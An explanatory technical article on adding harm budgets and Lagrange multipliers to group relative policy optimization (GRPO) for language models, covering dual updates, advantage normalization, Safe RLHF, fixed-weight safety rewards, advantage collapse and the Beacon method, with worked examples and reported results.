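# Lagrangian safety constraints in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)

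## Harm budgets, multipliers and group-relative training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built it to train models on mathematics, but the scores can come from any source, including a model that grades answers for harm. A Lagrangian safety constraint is one way to use such grades in training. The developer sets a limit on the average harm the trained model may do, and a penalty weight rises during training while the model is over the limit and falls while it is under. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that nobody had yet put GRPO into a constrained framework of this kind.

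The policy π is the model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. A reward r(x, y) scores how good an answer is, here mostly how helpful, and training shifts probability toward answers with high reward. A cost c(x, y) scores how harmful the answer is. Constrained methods keep these two scores separate instead of subtracting harm from helpfulness at the outset, because the developer wants as much helpfulness as possible but only needs harm to stay below a set limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes this separation from Safe RLHF, a 2023 constrained training system that predates GRPO.

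A model that refuses every request meets any limit on harm but is useless. Training therefore also has to discourage over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, states the requirement as an operator would: the model should help with at most a few percent of harmful requests and refuse at most a few percent of legitimate ones. Over-refusal can be discouraged through the helpfulness reward, since refusing a reasonable question earns little, or through a second cost with its own limit.

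### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning: an agent in some state picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The constrained version adds further quantities that must stay within limits. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave it a book-length treatment, with a single controller that optimizes one objective subject to inequality constraints on the others. For a chat model the process can shrink to almost nothing. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and then the episode ends. What remains is:

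maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The meaning of the budget d depends on the units of the cost. Girgis and colleagues use only costs that equal 1 when an answer breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is a violation rate, and d = 0.10 allows one answer in ten to break a rule. With a learned cost model on an arbitrary scale, d is much harder to interpret.

The constraint bounds only an average. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train agents to work within spending limits in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They point out that a policy under one pooled constraint can exceed the tight limits and compensate by spending less than the generous ones allow. Similarly, if one topic makes up a fifth of the harmful prompts, a model that complies with half of the requests on that topic and refuses all the others has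 a violation rate of 0.10. Lamb and colleagues give each spending limit a separate constraint. A safety team could do the same for each category of harm, though it would have more quantities to estimate.

The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the policy that maximizes this expression when λ is chosen to minimize it. This encodes the budget because, if the policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without limit, whatever the reward. If the cost is below d, the bracket is negative, the minimizing λ is zero, and L depends only on the reward.

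In practice training alternates between two steps:

1. Policy update. Hold λ still and improve the policy on the combined score r − λc.
2. Dual update. Measure the average cost Ĉ of recent answers and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.

Taking the max with zero is the "projection" in the projected dual update. Without it, λ could turn negative and training would reward the model for harm. The dual problem is to minimize over λ after choosing the best policy for each λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the slope of this problem as the budget minus the expected cost. Minimizing means moving against the slope, so the update uses the expected cost minus the budget. With several costs, each has its own budget and multiplier.

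Han sets a harm budget of 0.10, a step size of 0.5 and an upper cap of 10 on λ. If measured harm is 0.18, λ rises by 0.5 × (0.18 − 0.10) = 0.04. If λ was 1.00, a fully harmful answer now loses 1.04 points instead of 1.00 in the next policy update. If harm stayed at 0.18 for 80 steps, the length of Han's run, λ would rise by 3.2. Without the cap, λ would keep rising throughout training if no reachable policy met the budget.

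λ falls more slowly than it rises. With these settings, it can rise by up to 0.45 in a step if every answer is harmful, but fall by at most 0.05 if none is. Ten steps at a harm rate of 0.30 add 1.0 to λ, and removing it takes twenty steps with no harmful answers. Any tight budget causes this asymmetry. Han also updates λ with a moving average of the cost instead of the latest batch, which filters out noise but makes λ lag the policy by a few steps.

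A constrained run still requires tuning the starting value of the multiplier λ and the step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns that a large value for either can leave the agent with low reward, while a small value can leave it violating the constraint. The page also lists overshoot as a known problem of the method. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) shows single runs on simulated robots that oscillate dramatically between low reward and constraint violation.

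### Why a frozen multiplier is just a fixed weight

With λ fixed at 2, the Lagrangian is E[r] − 2E[c] + 2d. The last term does not depend on the policy, so the policy update maximizes r − 2c, the same objective a developer would get by subtracting harm from the reward with a weight of 2 and setting no budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) describes the same equivalence in general form. At any given moment, a constrained run is equivalent to a fixed-weight run whose weight equals the current λ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference between the two methods to the rule that adjusts the multipliers, so the developer does not have to choose them by hand.

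A weight sets how much helpfulness to give up for a reduction in harm, and developers rarely know which weight will produce a harm rate of 10%. Paternain and colleagues show that weights and budgets yield the same set of best available trade-offs, but they also note that there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost of the policy it produces. The developer therefore has to train with one weight, measure the result, and try another. *SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a method for training robot-control models, also argues that plain GRPO on r − λc doesn't enforce a boundary, so high-reward behavior can stay favored while it is over budget.

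The exchange rate also depends on details unrelated to safety, such as the spread of the reward model's scores. If a new reward model's scores spread twice as widely, a fixed weight must double from 1 to 2 to have the same effect. A dual update, if it works as intended, would raise λ until measured harm returned to the budget. Even so, Girgis and colleagues describe setting weights by hand and keeping them constant through training as common practice in fine-tuning large models.

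The value at which λ settles in one run of the dual update can't always be reused as a fixed weight. Moskovitz and colleagues call the assumption that it can "the scalarization fallacy". Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the best constrained policy may need to randomize, even though maximizing a single weighted reward never requires it.

A toy example with one borderline prompt and two possible answers shows the problem. The full answer has a reward of 1 and a harm of 0.2, while a refusal has 0 for both. If average harm can be at most 0.10, the best policy gives the full answer half the time. With a fixed weight λ on harm instead of a budget, the full answer scores 1 − 0.2λ and the refusal scores 0. The best policy is then to always answer when λ is below 5 and always refuse when it is above 5. At exactly 5 every mixture ties, so no fixed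 weight singles out the half-and-half policy.

Language-model training softens this, because it normally also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself (the KL term, defined below). Each λ then has one best policy, which changes smoothly as λ changes, though the change can still be steep. Suppose the reference model gives the full answer to the borderline prompt half the time and the penalty has a coefficient of 0.02, the value Han uses. Ignoring GRPO's normalization, the best policy gives the full answer 73% of the time at λ = 4.9 and 27% of the time at λ = 5.1. A fixed weight could meet the budget here, but the developer would need to know the right value in advance to within a couple of percent.

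Paternain and colleagues prove that the best λ yields the same optimal value as the original constrained problem, provided rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within the budget. The second condition is easy to meet when harm is the only thing budgeted, since a policy that refuses everything scores zero harm, but it is not guaranteed once over-refusal has its own budget.

### GRPO, step by step

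Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then widely used for the reinforcement learning stage of language models. Both algorithms need a baseline, because a raw score of 0.7 means little until one knows whether the model usually gets 0.9 or 0.3 on that prompt. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward. GRPO gets it from the other answers to the same prompt. One round goes as follows:

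1. Sample a group of G answers to one prompt from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 and Han uses 4. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on the company's reasoning model, used 16.
2. Score each answer, giving s₁, …, s_G.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the group-relative advantage, Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s), and every token of answer i receives it.
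5. Update the model so that answers with positive advantage become more likely and answers with negative advantage less likely, within limits.

The limits in the last step come from the objective, which in the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives is the average over the group, and over prompts, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, once an above-average answer has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. This limits how far one lucky group can move the model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, which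 is often the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001.

PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it in the loss, outside the group comparison. In constrained training, GRPO's normalization therefore rescales the reward and the cost but not the KL penalty, which changes how much the reward and the cost weigh relative to the penalty.

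Dropping the critic saves a lot of memory and computation, because the critic is typically about as large as the policy. The critic is also hard to train, since it has to predict the score from a half-finished answer, and the score usually arrives only after the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes this prediction harder, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. *DeepSeek-R1* also found that PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics benchmark after careful tuning, so the case for GRPO rests more on saving resources than on better results.

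GRPO doesn't train a critic, which saves more computation when a constraint is added. OmniSafe's version of PPO with a multiplier trains one critic for the reward and another for the cost. GRPO needs neither, and only has to give each sampled answer a cost as well as a reward.

GRPO has to sample several answers to each prompt. If they all get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing beyond the KL term. Increasing λ therefore can't teach the model to avoid harm on a prompt whose answers are all equally harmful. For this reason, Han selected harmful training prompts to which the starting model gave both harmful and harmless answers.

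### Where the multiplier enters

Each answer in the group is scored r − λ(c − d), which equals r − λc + λd. The λd term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group mean removes it. For example, if four answers have r − λc values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5, their standard deviation is about 0.22, and their advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With λ = 1 and d = 0.10, adding λd raises each score and the mean by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same.

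The budget d therefore affects the policy only through the dual update, which compares measured cost with d and adjusts λ. At a given λ, the same group of answers produces the same advantages whether d is 0.05 or 0.20.

The division by the standard deviation puts this in doubt. Tripling all four scores in the example again leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation triples too. If harm accounts for most of the score differences within a group, as it plausibly does on a harmful prompt, raising λ mostly scales up those differences, and the division scales them back down. Lamb and colleagues avoid the division by training with Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the group mean. Girgis and colleagues keep the division but normalize reward and cost separately before weighting them. Even when a dual update correctly raises λ at every step while measured harm is over budget,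 whether the change in λ still affects the policy after normalization has to be checked for each system.

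## Safe RLHF: the constraint trained with a critic

Training language models against a harm budget slightly predates GRPO. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It added a second learned model that scores harm and set a limit on the average score. It trained the language model with PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a multiplier on the harm score that changes during training. *Safe RLHF* describes its method as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning.

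### Separate judgments of help and harm

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one. An annotator who has to pick the better answer overall must decide for themselves how to weigh harm against help, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, following a scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset paper. Annotators first marked each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

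To test the separation of helpfulness from safety, the team had annotators label the first round's answers again with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Even with separate labels, they disagreed on about a third of the comparisons. PPO training on the single preference made the model notably more helpful but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did.

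### The cost model and its zero point

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences. Adding 5 to every score changes no comparison, so the scores have no natural zero. This is harmless for a reward, but a dual update has to compare the average cost with a fixed number. The cost model C therefore trains on the safe/unsafe labels as well as the comparisons. For a pair in which annotators judged answer y₁ more harmful than y₂, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of the paper, give the loss as

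−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The remaining terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Zero then stands for an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

A cost model trained only on comparisons correctly predicted 69.5% of harmlessness preferences but only 55.4% of safety labels. Its costs for safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. When the training data also included safety labels, the first round's cost model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly.

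Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer. They then replace it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every answer. This limit only loosely controls the probability of harmful answers, though the paper describes it as a control on that probability. An answer with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being unsafe, by the cost model's estimate. But a language model's answers also average −3 if 80% of them cost −6 and 20% cost +9, in which case a fifth of them are harmful.

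*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the average constraint with a high-confidence one. Another successor, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

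### The update rules

Each training step updates the model's parameters θ and then the multiplier:

θ ← θ − η/(1 + λ) · ∇[L_R − λL_C] − ηγ∇L_PTX

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C

L_R and L_C are PPO's clipped losses, computed from the reward advantages and the cost advantages respectively. L_PTX is an ordinary text-prediction loss on instruction data, which keeps the model from losing its general abilities. η and α are step sizes, and γ sets the weight of the text-prediction loss. J_C is the average cost minus the budget, estimated from a moving average of the cost model's outputs. (The paper writes this as the average cost *plus* d, so its d is the budget with the sign reversed.)

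Dividing by 1 + λ limits the size of the policy update. At λ = 1 the reward and the cost each have a weight of 0.5, and at λ = 4 their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Without the division, the weights at λ = 4 would be 1 and 4, so every increase in λ would also act as an increase in the learning rate. The ratio of cost weight to reward weight is λ to 1 either way. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* gives the same formula for PPO-Lagrangian in general.

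The division also affects the KL penalty. The conference version subtracts the penalty, with coefficient β, from the reward and adds it to the cost. Its combined weight is (β + λβ)/(1 + λ), which is β at every λ. The 2023 version uses β/2 in each place, so the combined weight is β/2. In both versions, the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the same weight as λ changes, and the cost's weight can approach 1 but never exceed it. A very large λ therefore amounts to ignoring helpfulness, but it can't make the cost overwhelm the KL penalty.

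Because the second rule updates the logarithm of λ, λ stays positive and needs no projection at zero. The extra factor of λ comes from taking the slope with respect to ln λ, and it makes λ change quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small. If λ starts at 1, α is 0.01 and the average cost stays 1 point over budget, the additive rule from the previous section would bring λ to 1.5 after 50 steps and 1.75 after 75. The logarithmic rule brings it to about 2 after 50 steps and about 4 after 75, and the growth keeps accelerating, with no upper cap in the rule as printed. A large λ also falls quickly once the model is under budget. But if λ has shrunk to 0.1 when a new violation begins, ten steps at the same 1-point excess raise it by only about 1%.

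The multiplier therefore changes slowly when it is near zero and quickly when it is large. The update rule has no term to damp oscillation, unlike multiplier updates based on control theory. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reused the division and the logarithmic step for models that take images as well as text.

### Three rounds of training

Safe RLHF started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of the evaluation prompts. In each round, the researchers collected answers from the current model, had them annotated, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these prompts to the training set.

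| Round | Resulting model | Budget for average cost | Starting λ | Step size α | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beaver-v1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.62% |
| 2 | Beaver-v2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.54% |
| 3 | Beaver-v3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.88% |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 also had higher Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head preferences. It gained 364 points in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness with human judges, and 245 and 268 respectively with GPT-4 as the judge.

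The whole pipeline produced these large gains. Between rounds the team changed the prompts, the preference data, the reward and cost models, the budget and the reference model for the KL penalty, so we can't tell how much the multiplier contributed. The paper also doesn't report how often the Beaver models refused legitimate requests. The helpfulness ratings would reflect some over-refusal, but the evaluation set came largely from safety categories and attack prompts, so it contained fewer ordinary requests.

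### The multiplier against seven fixed weights

In one experiment that bears on the multiplier itself, Dai and colleagues used reward shaping, their term for training on R − νC with the weight ν fixed. They trained models with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of safety, while weights of 5 and above favored safety at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF.

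This is decent evidence that the adaptive multiplier saves a search over fixed weights, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight could match it. The grid includes no weights between 2 and 5, and once an adaptive run settles at some λ, it optimizes the same objective as a run with the weight fixed at that value. The printed reward-shaping formula also lacks the division by 1 + ν. If the code lacked it too, the KL penalty in the ν = 100 run was a hundred times weaker relative to the cost, which may explain part of the run's poor result.

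For every method, the team compared checkpoints from the same training run, using a small human evaluation and separate scoring models, and kept one that had trained enough without over-optimizing. Applying this procedure to all methods makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the published Safe RLHF models reflect checkpoint selection as well as the dual update.

The paper plots λ and the moving average of the cost for the first round only, over about 300 steps. The λ axis runs from 0 to 6 and the cost axis from −6 to 2, so λ didn't stay close to its starting value for the whole run, and the cost didn't stay close to its budget. Dai and colleagues interpret the plot as showing that λ shrinks once the model satisfies the constraint, which avoids pushing harmlessness too far. They don't measure how far the cost swung around the budget or whether the swings shrank. Safe RLHF also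 came without a guaranteed rate of convergence, as Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### What changes without the critic

Safe RLHF computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which uses a critic's predictions to give each token its own advantage. Because the baseline comes from the critic rather than a group of answers, two sampled answers per prompt were enough.

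The scale of the advantages also changes, which matters more for the multiplier. The only normalization of rewards, costs or advantages given in the Safe RLHF paper is the division by 1 + λ, but the training runs may have used others. PaddleNLP's *RLHF* documentation lists reward normalization among the techniques supported by its PPO implementation, which is modeled on the Safe RLHF code. PPO for language models often normalizes advantages too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a version that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of each minibatch, a subset of the collected answers that usually covers many prompts. OmniSafe's code can standardize reward advantages over everything collected since the last update, but for cost advantages it computes only a mean. The cost then keeps its units while the reward doesn't, so the effect of a given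 λ depends on the scale of the cost.

| | PPO with a multiplier | GRPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Critics' predictions for reward and cost | Mean of the group |
| Scale of advantages | Often the standard deviation of a batch or minibatch | Usually the standard deviation of the group |
| Advantage given to | Each token | The whole answer |
| KL penalty | Inside the reward and the cost | Separate term in the loss |
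| Dual update | Average raw cost against the budget | Average raw cost against the budget |

A batch of two prompts with two answers each illustrates the difference in scale. On an ordinary prompt, a good answer has a reward of 1, a refusal has a reward of 0, and neither has a cost. On a harmful prompt, complying has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while refusing has 0 for both. With λ = 2, the scores r − λc of the two answers differ by 1 on each prompt. Raising λ to 4 leaves the difference at 1 on the ordinary prompt but increases it to 3 on the harmful one.

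Suppose a critic predicts the mean score of each prompt exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation of all four advantages preserves the three-to-one ratio, giving about ±0.45 on the ordinary prompt and ±1.34 on the harmful one. Raising λ has shifted the update toward the harmful prompt, as intended. GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation within each prompt, so all four advantages are ±1 at both λ = 2 and λ = 4. With only two answers per prompt, the model learns to comply with the harmful prompt when λ is below 1 and to refuse when it is above 1, regardless of the exact value. GRPO's division would also cancel Safe RLHF's factor of 1/(1 + λ), because that factor multiplies every score in the group equally.

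A group is also a small sample. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that means and standard deviations from small minibatches are noisy, and a group of 4 or 16 answers is smaller than most minibatches.

Training without a critic doesn't require dividing by each group's standard deviation. *REINFORCE++* (2025) has no critic and computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, for example 1,024 answers to 256 prompts. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral AI's reasoning model, tests GRPO with advantages normalized over each minibatch, over each group, or not at all. The team chose minibatches because group normalization gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, whose scores vary little, but it saw no significant difference in performance. Those runs had no multiplier whose effect the normalization could cancel, so they are weak evidence that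 the choice wouldn't matter in constrained training.

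## GRPO with harm as a fixed reward term

The simplest way to train for safety with GRPO is to score harmlessness, add that score to the others with a fixed weight, and train on the total. This requires no harm budget or Lagrange multiplier. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, which they believed was among the first works to use GRPO for several alignment goals at once.

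### Four scores with equal weights

Li and colleagues assembled 7,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, with responses rated from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They trained a small reward model to predict the four ratings and used the plain average of its predictions as the reward. They then ran GRPO, with groups of 4 and no KL penalty, on three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The scores before and after training, on prompts held out from it, were:

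| Model size | Safety | Actionability | Meaningfulness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.42 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.59 |
| 7B | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| 14B | 0.67 → 0.85 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.76 |

Every score rose, and safety rose most. However, the scores come from the same reward model that supplied the training signal, so they partly measure how well GRPO optimized that model. In a small human check, three annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from the 7B model and preferred the trained version in 72% of cases and the original in 10%, which supports the direction of the result. The evaluation prompts were all attacks, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal on ordinary requests.

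The design doesn't let developers specify a harm rate. An average safety score of 0.82 could mean that every answer scores 0.82, or that 18% of answers score 0 and the rest score 1. Averaging across criteria also lets high scores on other criteria offset a low safety score. Suppose a refusal scores 1.0 for safety, 0.9 for politeness, 0.6 for meaningfulness and 0.3 for actionability, which averages 0.70. A detailed harmful answer with scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 averages 0.75, so training favors it. Doubling the weight on safety would reverse the order.

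Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly support a rule such as keeping safety above a threshold and then maximizing the rest, and they suggest constrained training as future work. Unlike some fixed penalties, an equal-weighted average has no formal guarantee of meeting a limit. They tested the trained model on highly sensitive prompts and planned to raise the weight on safety and continue training if it failed, which is roughly a dual update done by hand. The model passed, so they never had to do this. Han writes that tuning weights this way usually produces a trade-off between safety and helpfulness that nobody chose.

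Equal weights also don't give the four scores equal influence. If safety scores vary from 0 to 1 within a group while politeness scores stay between 0.7 and 0.8, safety determines almost the whole ranking. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias toward high-variance rewards as a general weakness of GRPO with several objectives. *GDPO* (2026) adds that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes it regardless of the weights.

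A constant weight also can't respond when the balance between rewards shifts during a run. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model on the sum of two rewards, one for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and one for giving a safe final answer. The safety of the answers leveled off early, while the harmfulness of the reasoning kept rising and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts.

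A fixed reward can still reduce harm a great deal. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two rewards. On some prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the answer was harmful, as estimated by Jev, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. On other prompts, the reward was helpfulness minus the probability of a refusal. The success rate of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

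### Advantage collapse

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in GRPO itself in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They trained Qwen3 models and smaller, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with a reward that depended only on whether an answer was safe. In half of the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe, so all eight received the same reward and an advantage of zero.

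This is called advantage collapse, and it is also common outside safety. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports collapse rates of 28–45% in mathematics training. Across 245 training configurations, the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy.

When all eight answers in a group get the same harm score, the harm term contributes nothing to their advantages. This is fine if the answers are all safe, because the model already behaves well on that prompt. But if they are all harmful, the model gets no signal to avoid harm on the prompts that most need training.

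If a model answers a prompt safely with probability p, and the G answers are independent, the chance that a group contains both safe and harmful answers is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.02 and G = 8, this is 1 − 0.02⁸ − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15. So 85% of the groups for this prompt carry no information about safety. The formula is symmetric, so the chance is also 15% if the model is *harmful* 2% of the time.

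| Probability of the rarer outcome | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | ~100% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

For very rare outcomes the chance is about G × p, so doubling the group size roughly doubles it, at twice the sampling cost.

Adding a critic, as in PPO, wouldn't solve the problem. If the critic predicted the average score for each prompt exactly, eight equally harmful answers would again have advantages of zero. An inaccurate critic could give them negative advantages, but this would make those eight answers less likely without specifically making a safe one more likely. A method that learns only from the model's own answers can't reinforce a refusal that the model never produces.

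Scoring harm on a continuous scale avoids exact ties, but it can still reinforce harmful answers. If all the answers in a group are harmful and their scores differ slightly, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. The least harmful answer then gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

Collapse doesn't always stop learning, because each refusal the model happens to sample makes later refusals more likely, and therefore mixed groups too. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on attack prompts it had never refused, which raised its refusal rate on them to 48%. They then used supervised training on good refusals to make the behavior more reliable.

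### Unsafe diversification

Chen and colleagues observed that on difficult harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high during training while the unsafe answers became more varied in meaning, which they call unsafe diversification. They attribute this to the terms of the objective that still affect the model once the advantages are zero. These are the KL penalty (coefficient β) and an entropy bonus (coefficient h), which rewards the model for spreading probability over many answers.

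They prove that if all the answers within the model's reach are unsafe and have equal rewards, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^α, where α = β/(β + h)

Both coefficients were 1 in their runs, so α was 1/2. Two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would move to about 0.67 and 0.33.

The theorem assumes that the model can reach only unsafe answers, so it explains why those answers become more varied but not why they persist. It also depends on the entropy bonus, because if h is zero, α is 1 and the best policy is the reference model. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-R1* has no such bonus, so collapse can occur without diversification. Chen and colleagues' KL coefficient of 1 is 25 times the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. This high value may have held their plain GRPO runs close to the unsafe starting model and made the baseline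 weaker than necessary.

### Beacon

Chen and colleagues propose a training method called Beacon, which adds four things to GRPO:

- It pairs each group's highest-advantage answers with its lowest and trains only on the three quarters of pairs with the widest gaps.
- For every harmful prompt, it also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer. This gives the model a direction even when all of its own answers are harmful.
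- It scores answers to harmful prompts on safety alone. For benign prompts, it uses either the safety score or the average of safety, utility and honesty, whichever is lower, so a safe but useless refusal earns little.
- On benign prompts only, it adds a second KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

The table gives harmful-answer rates averaged over three benchmarks, and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can look dangerous.

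| Model | Harm: original / GRPO / Beacon | Over-refusal: original / GRPO / Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% / 33.0% / 1.9% | 0.8% / 0.8% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% / 20.0% / 2.1% | 0.4% / 2.0% / 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% / 30.8% / 21.5% | 1.2% / 6.4% / 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% / 13.0% / 8.2% | 0.4% / 25.6% / 0.4% |

The results for plain GRPO show that a fixed reward gives little control over harm or over-refusal. Over-refusal rose by less than two percentage points on the Qwen3 models, but from 1.2% to 6.4% on R1-Distill-7B and from 0.4% to 25.6% on R1-Distill-8B. Harm increased on Qwen3-4B, entirely because it rose from 8% to 32% on one benchmark, StrongREJECT.

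Beacon did much better than plain GRPO, but it is less clear that fixing collapse was the reason. On Qwen3-8B, three methods that Chen and colleagues class as remedies for collapse did no better than plain GRPO. ThinkSafe, the supervised method that supplied Beacon's reference answers, averaged 4.5% error over the harm benchmarks and XSTest, compared with 15.5% for GRPO and 1.9% for Beacon. Imitating good answers could therefore account for much of Beacon's gain over GRPO.

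The ablations are inconclusive. Filtering answers by advantage, without Beacon's other parts, reduced the average error to 5.2%, although discarding answers can't create a contrast in a group that has none. Another variant has an average error of 2.36% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%. These two figures are inconsistent, because over-refusal alone would contribute 3.6 points to an average over four benchmarks.

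### Why collapse also limits a multiplier

Beacon has no harm budget, and adding a multiplier to GRPO wouldn't remove the need for mixed groups. Suppose every answer in a group has the same cost c. Answer i then scores rᵢ − λc, and the group's mean score is r̄ − λc. The difference is rᵢ − r̄, which doesn't depend on λ, and neither does the standard deviation. If the developer normalizes the cost separately, each answer's cost advantage is zero, so multiplying it by λ has no effect. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because subtracting the mean has already removed the cost.

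On a prompt where the model always complies, λ therefore has no effect on the advantages. If the reward measures helpfulness on such prompts too, the advantages depend only on helpfulness, and training favors the most helpful harmful answers.

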